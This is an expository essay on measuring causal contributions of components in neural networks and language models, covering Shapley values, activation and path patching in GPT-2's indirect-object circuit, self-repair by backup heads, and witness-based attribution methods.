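Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, show why we can't assume that the most active parts contribute most, even though recording activity is much easier than removing thousands of combinations of parts. They measured each unit's contribution to the output itself at each moment, rather than to a performance score. Each unit's contribution therefore varies over time, and at any moment the contributions add up to the output.

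They began with a single artificial neuron that received 30 sine waves. When the neuron added its inputs, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When it doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. But when it passed the sum through the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, the contributions no longer had the same shape as the waves.

For example, if two inputs are 2 and 0.5, the output is tanh(2.5), or about 0.99. Adding the smaller input first raises the output by 0.46, but adding it second raises the output by only 0.02, because the output is already close to its limit. The smaller input's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.24. If the larger input fell to 0, the smaller one's Shapley value would rise to 0.46, even though it had not changed.

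Fakhar and colleagues next tested an echo state network, in which the connections between hidden neurons stay fixed and training adjusts only the weights that turn their activity into an output. They trained it to continue a chaotic series of numbers. The activity of neuron 32 stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, almost flat on their plots, yet the neuron made a considerable contribution. Among neurons with very similar activity, the contribution sometimes rose and fell with the activity, sometimes did the opposite, and sometimes showed no relation to it. This is partly because the output weights magnify some neurons' activity much more than others'. Removing a neuron also changes what the remaining neurons do.

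Anyone who had only recorded activity would probably have dismissed neuron 32. Recording alone can also lead researchers to credit components that play no causal role. Fakhar and colleagues cite work by Tremblay and colleagues, who decoded information about a task from macaque brain regions that had no causal role in it.

Our system of A, B and C also shows that we can't infer what a part is doing from its contribution. A and B make equal contributions, but one is active and the other is idle. A researcher who knew every contribution exactly would still have to record the parts' activity to find out what they were doing.

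### Larger networks and the case for scores

These early networks had very few units. Dixit (2025), in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, extended the analysis to multilayer perceptrons, image-generating networks, and Mixtral 8x7B, a language model from 2023. Each layer of Mixtral has eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to two of them. The model's 256 experts are very coarse units, each with more than a hundred million parameters.

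The main innovation is that a unit's contribution has the same dimensions as the output. For a network that generates images, each unit gets a separate value for every pixel, and these maps add up to the finished picture. A contribution in this form comes closer to describing a unit's role. If a unit's map were blank except around the eyes of a face, we would have a fair idea of what the unit was for. But a map doesn't show how a unit produces its contribution. The method also wouldn't distinguish A from B. If our system produced a picture when it worked and a blank screen when it didn't, A and B would each get a copy of the whole picture at one-sixth of its strength.

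Scores of this kind make a researcher less likely to overlook a part that has a substitute. Each of two healthy kidneys, for example, gets a value of 1/2 instead of 0. A value other than 0 also shows that the part makes a difference in at least one combination, which is evidence that it may belong to the mechanism. But a part with a value of 0 may also make a difference, because it can help in some combinations and hurt in others, and these effects can average out to 0.

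Fakhar and Hilgetag claim more broadly that ranking elements by how much each contributes is a step towards a mechanistic blueprint of the brain. But they add that "the Shapley value by default does not reveal mechanisms", because it doesn't show what computations the elements perform. They regard it as a way to decide which elements to study. In the abstract of a talk, ICNS Hamburg's *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, Fakhar concluded that working out causal contributions is "not sufficient to draw mechanistic conclusions". Fakhar was partly criticizing researchers who establish only that one node influences another, which is uninformative in a network where every node can influence others. Fakhar offered Shapley values as an improvement on this, so the remark isn't a rejection of scores.

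The Space Invaders network supports this modest view of the scores. Its 51 links form 1,275 pairs, and the scores helped to pick out the pair worth examining. But the player freezes because input −4 excites the neuron for doing nothing, and the loop that normally suppresses that neuron no longer does so. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to look at the wiring and the recorded activity to learn this. Once we know it, we can understand the freezing without knowing either link's score.

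## Component roles and effect scores in a language-model circuit

The network that played Space Invaders had 19 neurons. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, and each layer also has an MLP block with thousands of neurons. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research tried to explain how this model completes one kind of sentence. The circuit they described has since become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability.

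Wang and colleagues generated their test sentences from 15 templates. A typical one is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. But the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent, since other words could also come next. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model, presumably by a stricter standard.) The phenomenon is therefore only the model's preference for one name over the other.

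### One sentence, step by step

At each position in the text, an attention head compares a query from that position with keys from the same position and earlier ones. The matches determine how much the head attends to each position. The head then takes values from the positions it attends to and adds a transformed version of them to the residual stream.

In our sentence, duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the word has occurred before, and where. Previous token heads and induction heads supply similar information in two steps. At "went", previous token heads record that the preceding word was "John". Induction heads then match the second "John" to this record, so they attend from it to "went".

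S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") at the final word, "to", attend to the second "John" and carry the signal to that position. They change the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers copy the name they attend to, so Mary's logit rises. Two negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging keeps the model from being confidently wrong. The circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which take over the copying if researchers disable the regular ones.

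The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Together they carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

### The evidence for each role

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. They paired each sentence with an altered version that had three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output on the original sentence with its output on the altered one, but only along the direct paths from that head to a chosen destination, and held the other heads at their original values. With the logits as the destination, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer, then head) raised the logit difference most, while 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it.

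This picked out five heads but didn't show what they did, so Wang and colleagues looked at where the heads attended. On average, the three helpful heads put 59 per cent of their attention on the right name, and the more they attended to a name, the more their output favoured it. The researchers also tested copying directly by calculating what each head's output would be if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the output favoured most in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

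They then patched paths into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which is direct evidence of what these heads do.

The S-inhibition heads might have been transmitting the name "John" or its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that changed only one or the other. Let p be 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is reversed. Let t be 1 if the name signal is the original, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. The logit difference is then roughly

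2.31p + 0.99t.

The heads therefore rely more on position than on the name itself. Here, comparing magnitudes does help to describe a role, although the magnitudes are those of two signals in the same heads, not of two components.

The evidence for the earlier heads is thinner. Reversing the position information in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads lowered the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as reversing it in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. On sequences of random tokens, the main heads in both classes still attended where their roles predict. But Wang and colleagues say they ran out of time for further checks, such as whether the duplicate token heads' weights copy positions.

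They also left every MLP block running throughout. Disabling all the blocks after the first makes the model prefer the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.1, so these blocks do something necessary for the task, but their role is missing from the explanation.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in C work normally. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56. The circuit's value was 0.46 lower, or 13 per cent, so its faithfulness was 87 per cent.

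A faithful circuit may still leave out a redundant route to the answer, just as a model of the body with only one kidney leaves out the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked whether the circuit is complete. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the full model, so that

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. Nobody could try every K, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The gap was small when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is most of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what was missing. By this test the circuit is clearly incomplete, as they acknowledge.

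The minimality test checks whether any head in the circuit is superfluous. A head passes if removing it noticeably changes the logit difference after some set of other heads has already been removed. All 26 heads passed, with changes of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference of 3.56. The changes ranged from 0.04 for two backup name movers to 1.30 for duplicate token head 0.1. The test uses these changes only to decide whether each head belongs in the circuit. They shouldn't be used to rank the heads, because the researchers chose a different set of other heads to suit each one.

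A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. The smaller circuit was therefore more faithful, but Wang and colleagues preferred the larger one because it did better on the ordinary completeness tests. Both circuits did about equally badly in the search for worst cases.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction based on the components' roles. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating Mary's name too should lead to more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Making this prediction doesn't require knowing any head's score, though they concede that people could have thought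 of such sentences without the circuit.

### Discovery and interpretation

Finding heads and working out what they do are different tasks, although Wang and colleagues alternated between them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat them as two stages, in which researchers first identify a minimal part of the network that drives the behaviour and then give it an algorithmic interpretation. Researchers can state the first stage precisely as an optimisation problem, but the second usually takes a lot of manual work.

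Automated methods mostly address discovery. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes an early one, ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. ACDC treats the network as a graph, replaces the values on each connection in turn with values from an altered input, and deletes the connection if this barely affects performance on the task. Other methods estimate a score for every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones.

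Either way, the result is a list of heads and connections. For our sentence, the list might show that head 8.6 influences head 9.9, but not that 8.6 carries the position of a repeated name or that 9.9 copies names. Most of the evidence for those roles came from attention patterns, the copying test and sentences designed to separate two signals.

The list also depends on the size of the units that researchers score. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that components that coarser methods count as important contain many neurons that are irrelevant to the task. A high score for an MLP block is therefore not evidence that any particular neuron in it contributes to the task.

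### Patching in two directions

The scores themselves come in several kinds. Let x be the original sentence and x′ a comparison sentence, and let Y be the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Write Y(x; c from x′) for the logit difference when the model reads x but component c has the activation it had on x′. Corrupting c in the original run gives

loss = Y(x) − Y(x; c from x′),

and restoring c in the comparison run gives

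recovery = Y(x′; c from x) − Y(x′).

Researchers often divide both by Y(x) − Y(x′), so that a score of 1 means the whole effect of changing the sentence.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) expresses such measures in terms of mediation. The loss is the indirect effect, through c, of changing the sentence from x′ to x. The recovery is the total effect minus the direct effect, which is the part that bypasses c. The two are equal if effects add up, but they can be as different as possible if they don't. Suppose the answer depends on two parallel heads. If the model needs both, corrupting either one loses everything, and restoring only one recovers nothing. If one head is enough, corrupting only one loses nothing, and restoring either one recovers everything. The effect of patching a head is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether the patch corrupts or restores it.

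### Direct logit attribution

Another kind of score needs no second sentence. The residual stream at the last position is the sum of everything that components have written there, and the model computes each token's logit by taking the dot product of this sum with a vector for that token. We can therefore take the dot product with each component's output separately:

contribution of c = (output of c) · (u_Mary − u_John),

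where u_Mary and u_John are the vectors for the two names. This is direct logit attribution. Wang and colleagues used the version for a single name to show that a name mover's output favours the name it attends to.

GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, which complicates this sum. Suppose two heads write 6 and 2 in Mary's favour, nothing else contributes, and the model divides by 2. The heads then contribute 3 and 1 to a logit difference of 4. But the divisor depends on everything in the stream, so without the second head it might be 1.9, and the logit difference would be about 3.2. Removing the second head would therefore lower the logit difference by only about 0.8, even though the head contributed 1. Wang and colleagues didn't correct for the rescaling in their calculation, and found that attempts to approximate it gave similar results.

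Elliott Sober was writing about physics and genetics, so applying his distinction to transformers extends his argument, but the distinction fits them well. Direct logit attribution is close to counting the bricks each worker laid in a wall. Once we fix the normalization divisor at its actual value, we can say how much each component added to the logit without comparing the sentence with any other.

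The logits, however, provide a common measure of the heads' contributions only at the last step. Path patching shows that only a few late heads have a large direct effect on the logits. The duplicate token heads affect the answer mainly through other heads, so direct logit attribution gives them little credit. It can divide the credit among the heads that write the name, but it can't measure the share that belongs to the heads that determine which name is written.

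Patching does register these earlier heads, but it measures difference made, so it depends on the comparison. Wang and colleagues' results for the four S-inhibition heads show how much. The logit difference without patching was 3.55, and the last column follows from subtraction:

| What the comparison sentences changed | Logit difference after patching | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Names replaced, positions kept | 2.45 | 1.10 |
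| Position signal reversed, name signal kept | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| Both signals reversed | −3.16 | 6.71 |

The largest loss is six times the smallest, even though the heads and the original sentences are the same in every row. Each figure measures something different about what the heads transmit. None is the heads' true importance, and having all three is more useful than having any one.

Replacing a head's output with an average also involves a comparison. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences with three different names, so that the replacement would remove the information that a name was repeated. If they had used sentences that all contained a repeated name, the average would have preserved that information, and the heads that detect repetition might have looked unimportant.

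### Testing a described structure

The circuit's algorithm is itself a small causal model, and researchers can test it as a whole without scoring its parts. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a test succeeds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as a high-level causal explanation consistent with the network's low-level causal structure.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a final step that checks whether the two variables agree. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher assigns each variable a group of neurons, then makes the same change to both the algorithm and the network.

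Suppose the input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". The researcher now sets the algorithm's first variable to the value it would have if the first pair were a square and a triangle. The algorithm then treats both pairs as mismatched, so its answer becomes "true". She also gives the corresponding neurons in the network the activations they would have on that other input. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the network's answer should change to "true" as well. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and it is essentially activation patching combined with a prediction of the network's output.

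They built a small network by hand that passes every such test, including more than half a million that replace both variables at once. In the exact version of the theory, one disagreement refutes the description. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report the proportion of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. This proportion measures how well the description as a whole fits the network, and calculating it doesn't require determining whether the first variable matters more than the second.

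Ablation is a weaker test. Geiger and colleagues point out that an ablation study can help show whether a model uses a concept, but not how, because it compares only two conditions, the component working normally and the component disabled. The faithfulness test for a circuit has the same limitation.

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes close to an interchange intervention. They ran the model on the sentence in which John gives the drink, but replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from the sentence in which Mary gives it. According to the algorithm, "Mary" is now the name to discard, so the answer should be "John". The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, an almost complete reversal, and the name movers attended to "John" and copied it. This supports the described role better than a large drop after ablation would, because damaging almost any necessary part can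 cause a drop, but few changes would shift the output so far toward the other name.

Passing the test means less when the description contains little detail. For example, a model whose only variables are the input and the output describes any network correctly but explains nothing about how it works inside. Sun and Toneva add that aligning an algorithm with a network doesn't guarantee that the network implements it, partly because several algorithms and circuits may fit the same behaviour. Researchers must also find the right groups of neurons, which is difficult because one neuron often helps to represent several concepts. Geiger and colleagues account for this by letting researchers intervene on combinations of neurons.

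### Scores that decide what to keep

The same difficulty led researchers at Anthropic to replace neurons with other units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for a model's MLP blocks whose units, which they call features, are active only rarely and often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt they then draw an attribution graph, with active features as points and their effects on one another as arrows. The weight of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

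A = a × w,

where a is how active s is on this prompt and w is the strength of the connection. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the rescaling fixed, so the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input. They have in effect created a common currency for the steps inside the network as well as for the last one.

A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each feature influences the output, directly or through other features, and discard the least influential. This typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by only 20 per cent. Researchers still have to interpret the hundreds of features that remain. They label them mostly by hand, based on the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes, and group features that play the same role.

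One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. The graph shows one path working out the last digit and others estimating the rough size of the sum. To check this, they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, where the same reasoning would predict 92, and they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The broader division between the paths held up better, because disturbing the last-digit path left the estimate of size mostly intact.

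Because attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information moves from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. In our sentence about Mary and John, the S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend. A graph of this kind would show "Mary" reaching the output but omit the main reason that "Mary" got there and "John" didn't. Adjusting the pruning threshold wouldn't help, because the scores used for pruning don't include this effect.

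### Language models as circuit explainers

Circuit discovery is increasingly automated but circuit interpretation isn't, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models could interpret circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that receives an already discovered circuit. For each component, the agent makes observations, proposes a role, and then writes and runs an experiment to test the proposal.

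*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) leaves out the indirect object circuit because a model might have memorized it. The paper reproduces GPT-5's account of the circuit, which lists the main classes of heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. The account also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the repeated name's logit, whereas Wang and colleagues found that these heads redirect the name movers' attention.

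Khan and colleagues instead used 84 small transformers whose circuits and component roles they could determine from the underlying programs. The best agents assigned 79 per cent of the components to the correct category out of five broad ones and described 83 per cent of the tasks correctly. Describing individual components was harder, and no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1.

One of the small networks computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The agent said that one head attends mainly to the x's, but the head actually attends equally to all the earlier letters and averages a signal for "x" across them. The agent planned to test its description by ablating the head and checking whether the fraction went wrong. Ablation would make the fraction wrong under either description, so it couldn't show which was right.

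They also tried the agents on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, adding three numbers. Khan and colleagues worked out reference roles for ten components themselves, using 99 problems that the model answers correctly. They deliberately included some components that look important in the logits but have little causal effect. The contrast is clearest for three MLP blocks:

| MLP block | How often its output ranks the right answer in the top five tokens | Accuracy after zeroing it |
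|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 5.1% | 73.7% |
| Layer 29 | 39.4% | 100% |
| Layer 31 | 56.6% | 99.0% |

Layer 20 has the weakest signal in the logits of any block, but removing it has by far the largest effect.

The reasons differ from block to block. Layer 31 adds about 15.7 to the right answer's logit, but it also adds about 15 to the logit of each of the three numbers in the problem and about 14.5 to that of the sum of any two. Raising every candidate's logit equally wouldn't change the prediction, so most of this increase doesn't help the right answer beat the others. Layer 29 favours the right answer much more specifically, yet the model is still right every time without it, perhaps because the right answer still wins, but by less. Removing a block can lower accuracy only if it changes the top-ranked answer. When Khan and colleagues patched layer 29 with activations from a different problem,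 the logits moved a little, but never enough to change the answer.

Layer 20 is the block whose removal matters, but its role is the hardest to state. Its output doesn't point towards the answer or the sum of any two of the numbers. Khan and colleagues call it a "latent arithmetic feature builder", which is probably true but doesn't specify what the features are. Like the Webers with the vagus nerve, they know roughly how much difference it makes but not yet what it does.

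Three people judged the agents' descriptions of the ten components. The agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right, and the one based on GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at explaining the small circuits, but it got seven of these ten descriptions wrong, often because it mistook a strong signal in the logits for a causal role.

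## Backup components and misleading rankings

In the system of a gate, a signal and a spare, removing A left the output unchanged because B switched on. Transformers often compensate for damage in a similar way, though they rarely recover completely. A researcher who ranks attention heads by how much disabling each one harms performance can therefore rank backup heads above the heads they substitute for.

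### How later components compensate

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right next word. A researcher replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which adds nothing to that logit. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. But later components read a residual stream that now lacks the head's contribution, so their outputs change too. If those changes add 0.3, the logit falls by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use these numbers to illustrate their measure:

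self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Direct logit attribution measures the direct effect. Someone who only disabled the head would estimate its contribution at 0.2, less than half of what it was adding.

Wang and colleagues came across this in 2022, when they disabled GPT-2's three name movers and found that other heads copied the name instead. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured how much these other heads compensate. On their sentences, disabling the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their usual outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. This drop is good evidence that the backups carry out part of the repair, but it is only about half of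 the 1.11 by which their contribution had grown, presumably because other parts respond when the backups can't. Unlike the idle B, the backups as a group were already contributing before the name movers were disabled, and they contributed more afterwards.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer might also break later layers that rely on it. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20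 contributed much more. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Some of this repair happens without a substitute component. Late MLP blocks tend to lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lower it less when an attention layer that promotes that answer is missing. Rescaling the residual stream also contributes, because removing a head usually lowers the divisor and so enlarges every other component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to this rescaling.

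In tests of single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, self-repair was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and more than make up for the loss on another. Multiplying every ablation score by a fixed factor therefore would not correct for it.

It isn't clear why models have backup components, since nobody disables their heads in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so favors networks with spares. But McGrath and colleagues found backup components in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would have the same effect as dropout.

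### Preemption

Philosophers knew about this problem long before transformers existed. Holmes and Watson were one example. In another, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In the usual version, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Philosophers say that Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. If both rocks hit at the same moment, they call it overdetermination.

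Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have adopted a counterfactual theory of causation and overlooked its known problems. On this theory, an effect depends on a cause if the effect wouldn't have happened without the cause. Ablation tests for this kind of dependence, so it will systematically miss causes that have a substitute.

Mueller says that in a case of preemption, ablating components one at a time would find the primary cause and miss the backup. I think he is right about the backup but too optimistic about the primary cause. If Suzy doesn't throw her rock, Billy's still breaks the bottle. Likewise, if a backup is perfect, ablating only the primary cause doesn't change the output, so the method misses both. The name movers get nonzero scores only because their backups are imperfect. Gong and colleagues go further than Mueller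 on the backup, proving that a perfectly dormant one can have exactly the same activation, output gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that never does anything, so no score based on these can tell the two apart.

Mueller argues that missing even a few components out of thousands can matter, because models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, which would bias the omissions. Since networks are continuous, a partly redundant cause should still get a partial score, but he points out that researchers then apply a threshold, which removes components with small enough scores from the circuit. He concedes that the effects of causes in neural networks usually add together, which leaves each cause detectable, and that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. His argument is therefore strongest for preemption,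 which researchers had already documented.

He also points out that counterfactual dependence isn't transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Her survival depends on her ducking, and her ducking depends on the boulder, but she would have survived without the boulder. In the same way, a component can affect another component in a circuit but have little effect on the output.

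Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task that included a feature responding to things that come in order, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Their search had scored components by their effect on the model's final answer. Mueller repeated it, scoring them by their effect on that feature's activity instead. He found features earlier in the model that detect particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. These help explain how the model detects counting sequences, and the original search had left them out.

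### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Corrupting a head and restoring it can give opposite verdicts on whether it matters. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to sort the connections in a circuit into three types of gate:

| Gate | What the receiving component needs | Effect of corrupting one input | Effect of restoring one input |
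|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Every input | Large | None |
| OR | At least one input | None | Large |
| ADDER | Nothing in particular, since each input adds something | Some | Some |

They search for a circuit in both directions. Connections found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found both ways belong to ADDER gates. In GPT-2's circuit for Mary and John, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different roles. A ranking wouldn't contain this useful information about how the circuit is organised. The sorting is fairly delicate, though, because some ADDER connections end up in the wrong class if one search keeps many more connections than the other.

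The inputs to an OR gate are also interchangeable, so the gate doesn't distinguish the primary component from its backup. Nested gates are even harder to analyze. Chen and colleagues assume for convenience that each gate feeds directly into the output, but in our toy system the output is C AND (A OR B), so the OR gate feeds into the AND gate. If we corrupt one part at a time, we find only C, and if we restore one part at a time, we find none of the parts.

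Suppose a search like ACDC tests A first. It finds no change in the output, so it discards A. The output now depends on B, so the search keeps B and C. That circuit would produce the right output, but it includes B, the idle backup, and omits A, which was carrying the signal.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures such interactions as the loss from corrupting a component minus the recovery from restoring it. For name mover 9.9, the recovery is 2.575, the highest of any head, but the loss is only 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. The duplicate token heads have a recovery near zero and a positive interaction, because detecting a repeated name is useless unless other heads can act on it. Ranking by loss therefore puts 9.9, the most capable copying head, in twelfth place, while ranking by recovery leaves out most of the heads that detect the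 repetition.

They also found that disabling all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, whereas disabling only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Without the circuit, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name.

Their results also raise doubts about the label "backup". Wang and colleagues had found that four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers. Three of these have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working, so they look more like additional name movers than backups. Head 11.2, however, lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are gone.

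### Holding the spare at rest

Research on actual causation, which asks what caused a particular event, offers a way to count Suzy's throw as a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows us to hold other variables at their actual values while we change the suspected cause. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause.

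In the toy system, the actual values are A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, where 1 means that a part is active. Setting A to 0 stops the output if we hold B at 0. Setting C to 0 also stops it, while disabling B changes nothing because B was already idle. The scores are therefore 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. These scores reflect what each part was doing better than the Shapley values, which were equal for A and B.

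In the second system, A and B both send the signal all the time. B's actual value is 1, so if we hold it there and remove A, the output doesn't change. The witness test thus distinguishes two systems that respond identically to every combination of removals. But it gives neither A nor B any credit on its own in the second system, even though both are active. Witnesses solve the problem of preemption, but in cases of overdetermination like this one, we still have to remove the causes together to see that they matter.

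The test also depends on which variables we include. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) shows that if a model records only who threw, Suzy's and Billy's throws play the same role, so both count as causes. To tell them apart, we have to add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Adding such variables is easier in a neural network, where researchers can record every activation, but they must still decide whether to treat heads, neurons or something else as the variables.

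The definition requires only that some set of witnesses reveal the dependence. Each additional variable doubles the number of sets to search. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) prunes the search, but its method still requires exponential computation in the worst case. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the search with an average over randomly chosen sets.

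They give the example of a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all others without a check. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. It would still reject her if she were a man, because she would fail the credit check, or if her credit were good, because she is a woman. But she never actually failed a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed as a witness, a man in her place would get the loan. Their score ranks Alice's credit above her gender when it ignores witnesses, and her gender above her credit when it includes them.

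### Averaging over witnesses in a language model

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, bring this method to circuits. They choose a set M of heads to patch and a set W of later heads to hold as witnesses, and let everything else respond. With x for the original sentence, x′ for the comparison sentence and Y for the logit difference, the loss is

Y(x) − Y(x; M from x′, W from x).

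Averaging this over many choices of M and W gives the witness-integrated set effect. The average can also use the recovery instead of the loss.

In GPT-2's circuit for Mary and John, the backup name movers have a loss of 0.74 without witnesses, while the name movers have only 0.14. With witnesses, the ranking reverses, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The direction of computation helps explain the first ranking. A head can respond only to what happens in earlier layers, so more heads can compensate for an early head than for a late one.

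The choice of comparison sentence also affects the ranking. These figures come from sentences that replace only the second "John" with a third name. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* uses sentences with three unrelated names, and the four backups that resemble name movers then rank between 15th and 128th by loss, below name mover 9.9. Both papers find that the loss understates what a name mover does, but their results differ on whether the backups rank highest.

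Averaging over every set is too slow for a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a procedure, JuntaLearner, that learns which sets are worth testing. It gives each head an adjustable number that controls how likely the head is to be in the patched set. At each step it draws several sets, patches them, measures the losses and adjusts the numbers to favour sets with larger losses. The sets shrink as training proceeds, and for GPT-2 they contain 20 heads, then 10, 6, 3 and 1. A large set can include a head along with its backups and so reveal their joint effect, and the smaller sets help separate the effects of individual heads. The method then ranks the heads using the adjustments recorded during training.

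They tested it on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were the Mary and John task, making verbs agree with subjects, adding two-digit numbers, continuing a repeated list of words, and remembering which object is in which box.

Because a faithful circuit may have substitutes elsewhere in the model, they added a measure of what happens without it:

kill = (loss from patching the circuit) / (loss from patching every candidate head).

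A kill of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching all the heads. Kill can exceed 1, as the figures of 4.75 and 3.68 for GPT-2 would give about 1.29, so the summary scores cap it at 1. A circuit might also score well because it contains heads that the model needs for every task. The other measure, net, therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the kill. A circuit with a kill of 0.9 on its own task and an average of 0.3 on the others has a net of 0.6.

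These are the mean scores over the 15 combinations of model and task, with more weight on small circuits:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
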